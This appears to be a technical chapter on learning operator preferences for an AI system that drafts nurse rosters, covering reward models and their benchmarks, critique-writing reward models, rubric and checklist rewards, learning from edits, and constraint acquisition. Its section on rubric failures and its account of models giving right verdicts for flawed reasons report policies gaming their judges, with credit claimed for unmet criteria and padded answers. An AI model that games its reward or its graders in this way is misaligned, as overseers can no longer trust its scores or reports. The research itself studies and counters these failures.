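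A single score also cannot represent circular preferences. If the manager usually picks A over B, B over C and C over A, no three numbers can reproduce those choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that cycles appear when different attributes dominate different comparisons. Xing (2026) gives the exact condition for a single score to fit in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*. The log-odds for each pair, meaning the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, must add up to zero around every loop.

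Xing tested this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two language models. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, the circular part made up 4.2% of the pattern. If a single score were correct, sampling noise would produce 2.5% on average. The difference is enough to reject the single score statistically (*p* = 0.008), though the evidence weakened when Xing counted ties as half-wins. In practice, using a single score lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison. The votes also mix many people and questions, so the cycles may not reflect any one person's preferences.

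A more worrying failure can occur even when the majorities are not circular. Suppose three rosters, D, E and F, have true utilities of 2, 1 and 0. People choose D over E 60% of the time, D over F 60% of the time and E over F 88% of the time. The majority prefers the better roster in every pair, yet when the three pairs are equally common, the fitted model ranks E first. This happens because some advantages are easier to see than others. F may have an obvious gap in cover, while D's advantage is a fairer spread of weekends that takes some study to notice. The model treats E's lopsided win over F as a large difference in quality and so ranks E above D.

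More votes of the same kind won't correct this, because an even split can mean that two solutions are equally good or that people can't tell them apart. Response times may help. Xing analysed 31,854 choices in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and almost none about how much closer. Average response time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest gap. This was a test of eyesight, so the result may not carry over to rosters, but recording the time takes no extra effort.

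The same people differed sixfold in how strongly their choices followed the true gap. For small gaps, the information in a choice grows with the square of that sensitivity, so one answer from the most sensitive participant carried about as much information as 36 from the least sensitive. An obvious response is to model each person's reliability separately. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) proves that, with plenty of data and the right model, this yields less variable scores than treating everyone as equally reliable.

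Some disagreement reflects different priorities rather than noise. Suppose one manager picks B over A nine times in ten, because refused leave drives nurses away. A second manager, who worries about exhaustion, picks A over B nine times in ten. If each supplies half the data, B wins 50% of the comparisons, and the fitted scores are equal. The pooled model predicts the managers' choices correctly half the time, while a separate model for each manager would be right 90% of the time. The pooled model also gives the system no reason to avoid A, which the first manager usually rejects.

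If the second manager supplied only a tenth of the data, estimating each rater's reliability might make things worse, because the model could treat consistent disagreement as carelessness. Modeling each person's taste separately addresses this, and a later section covers how to learn a person's taste from few examples.

When choices are recorded without names, two managers with opposite tastes produce the same 50% as two managers who don't care. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify such hidden groups and that rankings of three or more solutions are necessary. Suppose we add roster C, halfway between A and B, and both managers place it in the middle of their own scales. Every pair still splits evenly in the pooled data, but C would come second in 54% of full rankings, compared with a third if the managers were indifferent.

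### Checking the fitted model

The basic check is the model's accuracy on comparisons left out of training. If a roster appears in both the training and test sets, the test is easier than it should be. Lambert suggests holding out 50 to 200 examples for use while tuning. With 50 comparisons, a score of 80% is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval of about 69% to 91%. The operator's inconsistency also limits how accurate any model can be. At the 80% match rate worked through earlier, the limit is about 89%, so a score of 97% on a small test probably means luck or leaked data.

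Accuracy doesn't measure how confident the model was. A calibrated model that predicts 70% for many comparisons is right on about 70% of them. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to its choice in each of a hundred comparisons and gets 75 right. A 90% prediction corresponds to a score gap of 2.2, and 75% corresponds to 1.1, so halving every score corrects the confidence for this group without changing any ranking. The expected calibration error is the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy over such groups, weighted by their size. Calibration matters whenever the system uses the size of a score gap, for example to decide whether to ask the manager or go ahead.

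An ensemble gives some idea of where a reward model's scores are unreliable. Engineers train several reward models on different samples of the comparisons, or from different random starts, and see how much their scores differ. The two sets of penalties above, (1, 0.70) and (0.40, 0.40), behave like a small ensemble. They agree about A and B but give 27% and 69% for the roster with 80 extra hours, so it would be useful to ask about that roster next. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models that share the same data and underlying language model can all make the same mistake.

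For text, engineers also need to check whether the reward model has learned shortcuts, such as favoring length or formatting over quality. They can pad an answer with repetition, or add headings and bold type, and see whether the score rises. On the ward, they could attach a longer explanation to the same roster. They can also try to predict the human choices from length alone. If this works nearly as well as the reward model, the model may have learned little else.

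A model can make the correct choice by using a shortcut. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that give reasons for their verdicts. In one example, OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 both picked the better set of advertisements. o3-mini praised emojis and clear labels, and gave none of the four reasons the human expert had listed. o3 counted characters, noticed a missing product name and matched three of the four reasons.

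### What benchmark scores predict

RewardBench 2 is harder than the first RewardBench, and leading models scored about 20 points lower on it. Malik and colleagues assembled its 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are unpublished questions from real users. The model usually has to find the one good answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. The best model in the published 2025 results averaged 84.1. It scored 98.4 on spotting off-topic answers but only 66.3 on judging whether answers followed precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter.

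One part of the test uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well on this part if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the differences in score among the right answers are smaller than the gap between right and wrong answers. A reward model that scored "red" far above "green" would train the policy to favour red for no good reason.

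Later tests look for narrower problems. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Long-form RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model's scores depend on an answer's length or an error's position in the document. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model can follow one user's criteria when two answers are similar in general quality.

How well a benchmark score predicts a reward model's usefulness depends on how the model is used. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding and other areas. The correlation between the models' benchmark scores and the quality of the answers they picked was 0.87. This strongly supports using benchmarks to choose a reward model for selecting among finished answers.

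The pattern was different when the same researchers trained policies with 17 reward models, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with very low benchmark scores gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the top-scoring models barely helped when they were built from a different starting model than the policy, even though both starting models were versions of the same Llama model. Malik and colleagues advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model into one's own training setup instead of using the finished model.

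Other evidence supports this. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models that write critiques and had similar benchmark scores. A policy trained with one kept improving, while the performance of a policy trained with the other collapsed even as its reward kept rising. A later section discusses this failure.

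Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. Ranking accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but a wrong score for an answer the policy almost never produces has little effect on training. Some mistakes help. If a policy often produces mediocre answers and rarely produces excellent ones, accurate scores can leave it stuck on the mediocre ones for a long time, and scoring those too low helps it move past them. Shang and colleagues proved this for a simplified policy, then designed versions of ranking accuracy that weight mistakes by the harm they do. These usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy, though the link was sometimes still weak.

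This is a reason to test the ward's reward model on the rosters the system currently drafts. The reward model could pick the best of sixteen drafts, and the manager could compare that draft with a randomly chosen one without knowing which is which. The test should be repeated whenever the drafting system changes, because a new system produces different rosters, which expose different mistakes in the reward model.

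## Learning from written comments, checklists and edits

The methods in the previous section use the manager's choice between rosters but discard any reason given for it. Comments, lists of criteria and edits contain more information, but they can't easily be used in the Bradley–Terry loss, so the system needs other ways to learn from them.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A *generative reward model* is a language model that writes a critique before giving its score or preference. Given rosters A and B, it might write that too much leave is refused in A and conclude that B is better. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning on pairs that people have judged. The model writes several critiques of the same pair, and each critique gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the human choice and 0 otherwise. A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO),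 then makes the critiques with above-average rewards more likely.

This kind of reward works well in mathematics because a bad argument rarely ends in the correct number. But when a model compares two rosters, a guess is right half the time. Suppose the model finds the real fault in 40% of pairs and always gives the right verdict on those, but guesses on the rest. It will get 70% of its verdicts right, and training will reward all the right ones equally, even though 43% of them follow a critique that missed the fault.

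Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often models reach a correct verdict with a flawed critique by comparing their critiques with human critiques of the same pairs. The critique was flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a specialised reward model with 7 billion parameters. On mathematical problems, the same models almost never reached a right answer by invalid reasoning.

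Binghai Wang and colleagues, whose o3-mini and o3 example appeared in the previous section, used a stricter measure. They split each human explanation into separate reasons, asked each model for five reasons, and had another model match the two lists one to one so that a vague remark couldn't count as several reasons. Even the best of 19 recent models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons.

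Training on verdicts alone made this worse. The share of human reasons that the model recovered fell from 25% to 21% overall, and from 24% to 17% on creative writing. The share of the model's own reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Checking the evidence takes work that a reward for verdicts does little to encourage, and the model gradually stopped doing it.

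The researchers then multiplied the reward for the verdict by a score for the reasons, so a correct verdict with no matching reason received no reward. The share of human reasons recovered rose to 37%, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. The larger of their two models scored 82.0% on JudgeBench, a test of difficult judgements, compared with 75.7% after training on verdicts alone. Rewarding only the reasons failed because the model then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

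All these figures measure agreement with what particular annotators wrote down. If the manager overlooked a real fault in roster A and the model found it, the model would get no credit. Training on reasons therefore also pushes the model to overlook the faults that annotators overlook.

### Rewarding critiques that match human ones

The method that Zongqi Wang and colleagues propose, RM-NLHF, starts from a human critique such as "A refuses a hospital appointment and leaves a new nurse alone." A language model picks out the core arguments in this critique and in the AI's critique, ignoring minor quibbles. It then calculates how far they overlap, using a score that falls if the AI omits a human argument or adds one the human didn't make. The reward is:

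- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right but the overlap is 0.5 or less
- 1 + *λ* if the verdict is right and the overlap is above 0.5

The number *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus for a good critique.

GPT-5 mini judged critiques more accurately when it compared their core arguments with the human critique than when it judged them directly, although the direct method is simpler. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand, it classified 86% correctly with the comparison and 49% without it. The sample is very small, but the gap is large, and it also appeared with stronger and weaker models.

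Most preference data contains no human critiques. Giving the bonus only where a critique existed worked worse than ignoring the critiques, which the researchers attribute to conflicting rewards across the two kinds of data. So they trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the bonus from the two answers and the AI's critique. They kept updating MetaRM during training because the AI's critiques changed and a frozen version became less and less accurate.

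With the critique bonus, the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 63.4% accuracy across seven tests, a modest gain over 61.6% without it. The difference was clearer when the researchers used each reward model to train a policy. Four other language models judged the results, and the policy trained using the reward model with the bonus won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%.

RM-NLHF reduces each human critique to a single bonus. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep more of its content. They took 12,000 pairs of answers with human critiques and had a language model turn each critique into key points. They then trained a *key-point writer* to produce such points from the question and the two answers alone, and a checker to label each point as matched, missing or incorrect in a given critique. With *m* matched, *u* missing and *e* incorrect points, the critique's score is:

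2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*)

Suppose a good critique of rosters A and B should cover five points. The AI gets three right, omits the new nurse, and wrongly claims that B needs less overtime. Its score is 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. If it had left out overtime, the score would have been 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission does. As in RM-NLHF, only critiques with the right verdict get this bonus.

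Another 48,000 pairs had a preference label but no critique. For each of these, the key-point writer proposes several lists of points, and the checker scores the same set of AI critiques against every list. The writer gets a higher reward for a list that ranks critiques with right verdicts above those with wrong ones. On the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, its lists must also reproduce the finer ranking given by the human key points, which helps keep the writer close to human reasons.

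When all the model's verdicts on a pair are wrong, every reward is zero and GRPO has nothing to learn from. EnGRICH then picks one of the failed critiques and shows the model which key points it missed or got wrong, without revealing the right verdict. If the model's second attempt reaches the right verdict, it replaces the first. After training, the reward model works without the writer or the checker.

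Li and colleagues compared several ways of training on two small language models. The table gives average accuracy over seven tests.

| Training | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Reward for verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Imitating human critiques made the smaller model worse. This is consistent with NVIDIA's earlier result that training a model to write out raters' reasons lowered its accuracy. Human critiques seem more useful for scoring the model's own attempts than as text to copy.

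Li and colleagues also tested the larger model with parts of the method removed. When they used key points only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, the average fell to 67.4%, the same as with no critiques. It fell to 66.7% when they gave the key-point writer no further training after the initial stage. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore depends on extending the human reasons to new pairs. Without the key-point bonus, the average was 68.2%, and the share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques rose from 17% to 26%. The second attempts added about one point.

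The better critiques also helped in later training. Training with the EnGRICH model raised a policy's score on Arena-Hard v2, a test on difficult user requests, from 15.2 to 21.4. Training with a reward model that had learned only from verdicts raised it to 19.2. Nobody has shown that the gains would be as large for a reward model that already writes good critiques.

### Checklists and rubrics as rewards

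The ward manager could also write down what a good roster requires before seeing any. A *rubric* is an explicit list of criteria against which a solution is checked or scored, and a checklist is a rubric made up of yes-or-no questions. Suppose roster A leaves the new nurse alone at night and roster B doesn't:

| Criterion | Weight | Checked by | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No newly qualified nurse works a night alone | 1.0 | Program | No | Yes |
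| Overtime is 30 hours or less | 0.7 | Program | Yes | No |
| Each refusal comes with a considerate explanation | 0.3 | Language model | Yes | Yes |

A solution's score is usually the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all criteria. A scores (0.7 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.50, and B scores (1.0 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.65. A policy can train directly on these scores, without comparisons or a fitted reward model.

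Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, applied this formula to medical and scientific questions. For each question, a language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. It labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. For example, one essential criterion for a question about a patient with dangerously acidic blood was that the answer recommend a particular cautious dose of sodium bicarbonate for the first four hours. A second language model checked the policy's answers against these criteria.

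The researchers also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating from 1 to 10. This worked slightly better than adding up fixed weights, though it is harder to see where a rating came from. On HealthBench, a medical test written by physicians, policies trained this way scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for policies trained on ratings without a rubric. Policies trained with rubrics written by people instead of the AI scored about the same, at 34.8%.

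The list format accounts for only part of this gain. A policy trained with a judge that had no rubric but could compare each answer with the reference answer scored 31.7%, and one trained on rubrics that the AI wrote without seeing a reference answer scored 32.0%. The expert knowledge in the reference answers seems to have mattered at least as much as breaking it into criteria. The importance labels mattered little, and removing them raised the score in one experiment from 37.2% to 38.8%. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, which probably favours policies trained on rubrics, but the method also improved scores on a multiple-choice science test, though by less.

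*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to everyday requests, which have no reference answer. Small language models attempted each request, with varying success. A larger model then used the attempts to write a checklist of possible failures, rating the importance of each from 0 to 100. These checklists led to better policies than checklists written from the request alone.

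The larger model also graded the answers, scoring each item from 0 to 100 25 separate times and averaging the scores to get a stable result. Language models are poor at some simple checks, such as counting letters, so the system also wrote a short program for any item that code could check exactly. It then averaged the program's result with the model's grade. The researchers used DPO to train the policy on the 40% of answer pairs that differed most on at least one item.

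Programs and language models make different mistakes when checking answers. When a user asked for a Spanish translation, one answer was gibberish in several languages. The program classified it as Spanish and scored it 100, while the language model scored it 0. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study that combined the two kinds of check across tasks instead of within one answer. The study used exact checks for questions with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended ones, which worked better than using either alone.

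Of the methods compared, only checklist training improved the policy on all five tests. On FollowBench, which tests requests with several conditions, it raised the share of answers that met every condition from 71.4% to 75.3%, while training with Skywork, a leading reward model at the time, lowered it to 69.5%. But the paper's title overstates the results, because on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, the policy trained with Skywork won 44.8% of comparisons and the checklist policy 36.2%. The checklists were also poor at recognising unsafe answers, and grading took about four days on eight high-end processors.

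Another weakness of a weighted average is that a strong result on one item can make up for a failure on another, even though the researchers define an acceptable answer as one that passes every item. On the ward, a roster that leaves the new nurse alone could still score highest if it did well enough on the other items.

### Where rubric rewards fail

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied these failures most thoroughly, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong language model as the judge, then had a panel of three more capable models recheck the answers against the same criteria.

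With the weak judge, the policy increasingly got credit for criteria it hadn't met. At the start of training on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge newly marked as satisfied. By the end, it rejected 65%. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They accepted half of a two-part criterion, treated something implied as if it were stated, or gave credit for a related topic. If a ward's criterion is "Overtime is below 30 hours and shared evenly", a judge might check only the hours. Splitting it into two criteria should help, and a program could check both.

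A better judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. When a panel of three models used the rubric, it preferred the policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained one on 86% of medical questions. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained policy on 78%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers were 1.1 points more complete, but 0.9 less accurate and 2.9 less concise.

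Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the cause is what the criteria reward. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% went to errors or content it should avoid. People can list the facts an answer needs far more easily than all the ways it can be wrong, so the policy can raise its score by writing more. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the judgment that the answers got worse also comes from language models. Still, as a simple precaution, the ward manager could compare a few rosters without looking at the rubric.

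Fixed criteria are easier to exploit. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, randomly ignored 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no trick earned a reward every time. All answers to the same question were still scored on the same criteria, which kept their scores comparable. In the later part of training on scientific questions, a stronger judge gave the policy an average score of 57.4%, compared with 50.4% when all the criteria counted at every step. On medical questions the gain was only two points. Dropping near-duplicate criteria together worked better still, because any duplicate left in would keep rewarding the same trick.

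Dropout only slowed the decline. Quality on the scientific questions fell 16 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 22 points without it. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the policy's answers did worse than changing nothing.

Other methods change the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects before training starts, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training in response to the policy's errors. A later section covers how experts can also comment on the policy's answers in repeated rounds.

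### Working out what an edit means

Many operators never write a comment or a rubric, but they do correct drafts. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao et al., 2024) set out the basic method for learning from these corrections. Its method, CIPHER, compares the system's draft with the user's version, infers a preference that would explain the changes, and uses that preference when writing later drafts, without retraining the language model. CIPHER beat the alternatives on two writing tasks, but GPT-4 simulated the user, and the researchers left tests with people for future work.

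*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) uses a simple prompt to infer preferences from a user's edits. A language model sees an article summary before and after the user's revision and lists the preferences it infers, such as those about sentence length and tone. The next request for a summary includes this list and an instruction to follow it closely. The prompt also asks the model to infer preferences from what the user left unchanged, though an unchanged passage is weak evidence of approval.

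The reason for an edit can be hard to infer. Suppose an AI drafts a roster that gives a newly qualified nurse the night shifts on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. An experienced colleague also works the first two nights, but on Thursday the new nurse is alone. The manager gives Thursday night to someone else, perhaps because a new nurse shouldn't work a night alone, or perhaps because nobody should work three nights in a row.

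Both explanations fit the edit, though not equally well. If the manager wanted to protect the new nurse from working alone, Thursday was the only night to change. If the problem was the run of three nights, changing any of them would have solved it, so the chance of picking Thursday was about one in three. A system that assigned the explanations equal probability before the edit should now assign the new nurse explanation a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 75%. If it stores only the more likely explanation as a rule, that rule has a one in four chance of being wrong, even if no third explanation exists.

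Only the first rule forbids a roster in which the new nurse works a single night alone, and only the second forbids three nights in a row for an experienced nurse. Repeating the same correction on similar rosters would add little certainty about which rule is right, but asking the manager about one roster on which the rules disagree could settle it.

The system can also postpone interpreting the edit. *DoubleAgents* (2025) uses prompts that tell a language model to describe what the user changed and in what circumstances, without guessing why. One example records that the user replaced "Best regards" with "Thanks" in a first email to someone about available dates. On the ward, the system would record that the manager moved the new nurse, who had already worked two nights that week, off a night with no experienced colleague. This keeps the facts that both explanations depend on, so later edits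 can help decide between them.

Edits can also train the policy itself, and *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes two ways to do this. The first trains the policy to reproduce the edited version, as it would a demonstration. The second assumes only that users prefer the edited version to the original, and uses the two as a pair for preference training. This assumption is safer because users may repair a draft only partly. Unusually, the policy generated only one of the two versions in the pair. The pair also leaves the ambiguity unresolved, because the edited roster avoids both the lone night and the run of three, and training can reward either difference.

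*Promptile* (2026) describes a system that stores preferences as text instead. It reuses fragments of a person's earlier instructions and records what the person does with them. If the person keeps rewriting a preference in the same way, the system saves the new wording and suggests it first in similar situations. It ranks fragments lower if the person often rejects them. A later section discusses whether such corrections should become lasting rules.

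Asking people to check the inference seems to help. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) built a preference model whose main dimensions are described in plain language, so people can read and change what it has inferred from their choices. In two experiments, one with 450 people on moral dilemmas and one with 449 on choosing films, participants' corrections made the model better at predicting choices it hadn't seen. The model had learned from choices rather than edited drafts, but the same check would suit the ward. The system could show the manager "New nurses shouldn't work nights alone" and let the manager change it to "Nobody should work three nights in a row" before the next roster.

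## Turning objections into constraints

After the manager confirms that new nurses shouldn't work nights alone, the system still has to decide how strictly to apply the rule. That usually depends on whether any gain elsewhere would make a violation acceptable.

A rule is a hard constraint if no gain would justify breaking it. For example, no saving in overtime would justify cutting the 11 hours' rest between shifts. If a big enough gain would justify a violation, the rule is either a soft constraint or an ordinary preference, which differ in where the penalty starts. Under a preference for less overtime, every extra hour makes a roster slightly worse. Under a soft constraint such as "Keep overtime to 30 hours", only the hours above 30 count against a roster, so one with 20 hours is no better than one with 30.

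Treating a preference as a hard constraint can leave no valid roster. In rosters A, B and C, avoiding one leave refusal takes five hours of overtime. Suppose the manager writes "Keep overtime to 30 hours and don't refuse any leave", and the system makes both hard constraints. A roster with 30 hours of overtime refuses three leave requests, and one with no refusals needs 45 hours, so the solver finds no valid roster, even though the manager might have been happy with roster C.

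The opposite mistake lets the search break a rule whenever doing so improves the total score. Suppose the system deducts 2 points for leaving a new nurse alone at night and 1 point for every ten hours of overtime. A roster that breaks the rule once but saves 30 hours of overtime then scores 1 point higher. If the system deducts 5 points instead, a roster that breaks the rule must save more than 50 hours to score higher, and a search through thousands of rosters may well find one that does.

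*Ontology-Mediated Neurosymbolic Constraint Acquisition from Multiple Stakeholders* (Bischof, Kainz and Valerio, 2026) sorts constraints by their source. Its design, for a Siemens project, schedules electric car charging at a business park. It treats the physical limits of the equipment as hard constraints and drivers' requests as soft constraints with priorities. This is a reasonable default, but the rule about new nurses comes from a person and is still hard, so the system has to ask people whether the constraints they give are hard or soft.

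The design also checks each new request against only the hard constraints. For example, a request for 90 kilowatt-hours fails if the driver's battery holds 60. The software returns the smallest set of constraints that clash with the request, and an AI assistant uses that set to explain the problem and ask for a revised request. A request for a full charge by 16:00 passes this check but may be impossible to meet when many cars plug in at once. The scheduler then relaxes the lower-priority requests and might deliver an 80% charge instead. Bischof and colleagues haven't yet built the part that handles preferences, and they warn that people may exaggerate their needs to get a higher priority.

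### Asking questions that split the possibilities

Many operators can recognise a bad roster but can't state the rule it breaks. Research on this problem, known as constraint acquisition, began in the early 2000s. *Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data* (2026) describes two approaches. Passive methods learn from solutions and non-solutions already labelled as such, and active methods question a user who knows the problem but can't express its constraints.

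An active method keeps a list of candidate rules that fit the answers so far and picks questions that split the list. Suppose the manager agrees that nurses need an experienced colleague at night for some time after qualifying, but has never worked out how long. The candidate periods are 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21 and 24 months. The system shows a roster in which a nurse who qualified 13 months ago works a night alone. If the manager accepts it, only the four shorter periods remain. The system then asks about a nurse who qualified 7 months ago and, if the manager accepts that too, about one who qualified 4 months ago.

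Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the list, so eight equally plausible rules need at least three answers. Asking first about the nurse who qualified 4 months ago would be risky, because a rejection would leave seven of the eight rules.

The roster in the question has to be acceptable in every other way. If it also left five leave requests unmet, a rejection from the manager wouldn't show which fault was the reason. *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* (Balafas, Tsouros and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses questions that satisfy every rule learned so far and break at least one candidate rule.

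Crossing rules off the list is risky when people make mistakes, because one wrong answer removes the true rule for good. Balafas and colleagues instead give each candidate a probability and update it after every answer. If the manager answers correctly 90% of the time, accepting the first roster leaves the four shorter periods with a probability of 22.5% each and the four longer ones with 2.5% each. A later answer can still raise the probability of a longer period.

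The number of questions can grow quickly. If any two of 20 nurses might be unable to work together, the system needs at least 190 answers in the worst case, one for each pair. *Redundancy Is All You Need (for CSP Sparsification)* (2024) cites a proof by Bessiere, Carbonnel and Katsirelos of similar lower limits for many types of constraint, even when the system can ask about part of a solution.

To ask fewer questions, Balafas and colleagues start with a few accepted solutions and look for patterns that hold in all of them, but some of these patterns are coincidences. If the diagonals of two solved 4×4 sudoku grids both contain four different numbers, the software proposes a rule that they must. On the ward, it would propose a similar false rule if two accepted rosters both gave the same nurse Sundays off.

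The software then tests each proposed rule by showing the person a solution that breaks it. If the person accepts the solution, the software drops the rule but checks whether a version covering fewer items still holds. Finally, it asks questions to find simple rules that the patterns missed. In the experiments, testing the proposed rules was crucial for recovering the correct ones from few examples.

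Explanations can reduce the number of questions further. Balafas and colleagues describe an earlier system, LLMACQ, which uses a small language model to identify the violated constraint from the user's explanation. It needed orders of magnitude fewer questions than a leading method that doesn't use explanations.

### Turning a written objection into a check

The comment "Don't leave the new nurse alone at night" contains most of the rule. The system first translates it into a check that a program can run. For example, if a nurse who qualified less than 12 months ago works a night shift, someone who qualified earlier must work it too. It then runs the check on rosters the manager has already judged. Roster A should fail, and those the manager accepted should pass. The manager confirms the rule before it takes effect.

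Checking against the old rosters catches some translation errors. If the language model had written "New nurses never work nights", the check would reject an accepted roster in which a new nurse worked a night with an experienced colleague. If it had written 12 weeks instead of 12 months, roster A would reveal the error only if its new nurse had qualified between 12 weeks and 12 months earlier. Bischof and colleagues describe the same weakness in their design, which catches a mistranslation that conflicts with a hard limit but misses one that doesn't.

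After the translation, a conventional solver should usually build the roster. *SCHEDBench* (2026) tested 13 language models on scheduling problems described in words, and most attempts to produce valid schedules directly failed. Rewording a problem could also change whether a model met the constraints. The test didn't cover extended reasoning, which might help. In *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) had smaller language models describe the tasks, resources and constraints in a compact formal language, and left the search to a solver. On 300 problems, every small model they tested produced valid schedules more often this way.

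When there are few old examples, the system can test a rule on new ones. TRACE, the algorithm in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026), treats any rule extracted from a comment as a proposal. It generates several solutions that satisfy the rule and shows them to the user one at a time. It drops the rule if any reply contradicts it, and adopts the rule after a fixed number of tests without a contradiction. It then looks for another rule to add.

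Suppose TRACE is testing the rule that a user wants films from the 1980s. The reply "I wanted something from the 90s" contradicts that rule and suggests another. "I wanted a comedy" also suggests a rule, but it doesn't contradict the one being tested. If each test has a 30% chance of exposing a wrong rule, a wrong rule has a 17% chance of passing five tests and a 3% chance of passing ten.

Comments can greatly reduce the number of rules to test. They change the proven bound on the number of tests from one that grows with the number of candidate rules to one that grows with *K*/*p*, where *K* is the number of true rules and *p* is the chance that an informative reply reveals a missing one. With 200 candidates, 4 true rules and *p* = 0.5, the bound falls from 200 to 8, ignoring constants and logarithms. This result assumes that the system never extracts a false rule. In a separate experiment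 with false rules added, TRACE held up better than a method that adopted every rule immediately, provided TRACE could still recognise contradictions reliably.

On a film recommendation task, TRACE's final suggestion met the user's requirements 73% of the time after at most 20 suggestions and 86% after at most 60. The best results from prompting a language model with the same feedback were 42% and 48%.

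TRACE can still adopt a rule that is too strict, such as keeping new nurses off nights when they only need to avoid working nights alone. Every roster that follows the stricter rule also meets the real requirement, so the manager may never object. The method of Balafas and colleagues complements TRACE's test by showing a solution that breaks the rule, which would probably reveal the mistake.

The final confirmation can include a similar example. The system could show the manager the rule in plain language and the best-scoring roster it excludes, so the manager can see what would be lost before approving the rule. Later sections cover objections to a whole line of search and how to revise stored rules.

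### Learning a cost from safety judgements

Some objections are too vague for a program to check. A manager may be able to tell which of two rosters is riskier for patients but not define the risk. In that case, the system can train a *cost model*, which works like a reward model but estimates harm. The policy then maximises reward while keeping the average cost within a limit *d*:

maximise E[*r*(*x*)] subject to E[*c*(*x*)] ≤ *d*

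Here *r* is the reward, *c* is the cost, and E is the average over the solutions that the policy produces. The usual way to train on this goal is to combine both parts into one formula, the Lagrangian:

*L*(*π*, *μ*) = E[*r*(*x*)] − *μ* · (E[*c*(*x*)] − *d*), with *μ* ≥ 0

*μ* is the penalty per unit of cost. Training adjusts the policy to raise *L* and adjusts *μ* to lower it, so *μ* rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls while it is under.

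Of two new rosters, G scores −3.0 and H scores −3.6. One night in G relies on a colleague who may call in sick, so the cost model predicts an average of 0.2 nights with a new nurse alone. H has no such risk. With a limit of zero, G's adjusted score is −3.0 − 0.2*μ* and H's is still −3.6, so H scores higher only if *μ* is above 3. If *μ* starts at zero and rises by the average cost after each round, it passes 3 in round 16, and the policy switches to H. At the ward's starting penalties, a *μ* of 3 makes one violation count as much as 30 hours of overtime, which the manager can judge more easily than *μ* itself.

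The limit applies to the average, so it isn't a hard constraint on each roster. With a limit of 0.1, the policy could produce G half the time and H the other half, even though G has twice the permitted risk. A rule that a program can check, such as the 11 hours' rest, should therefore go into the solver rather than a cost model.

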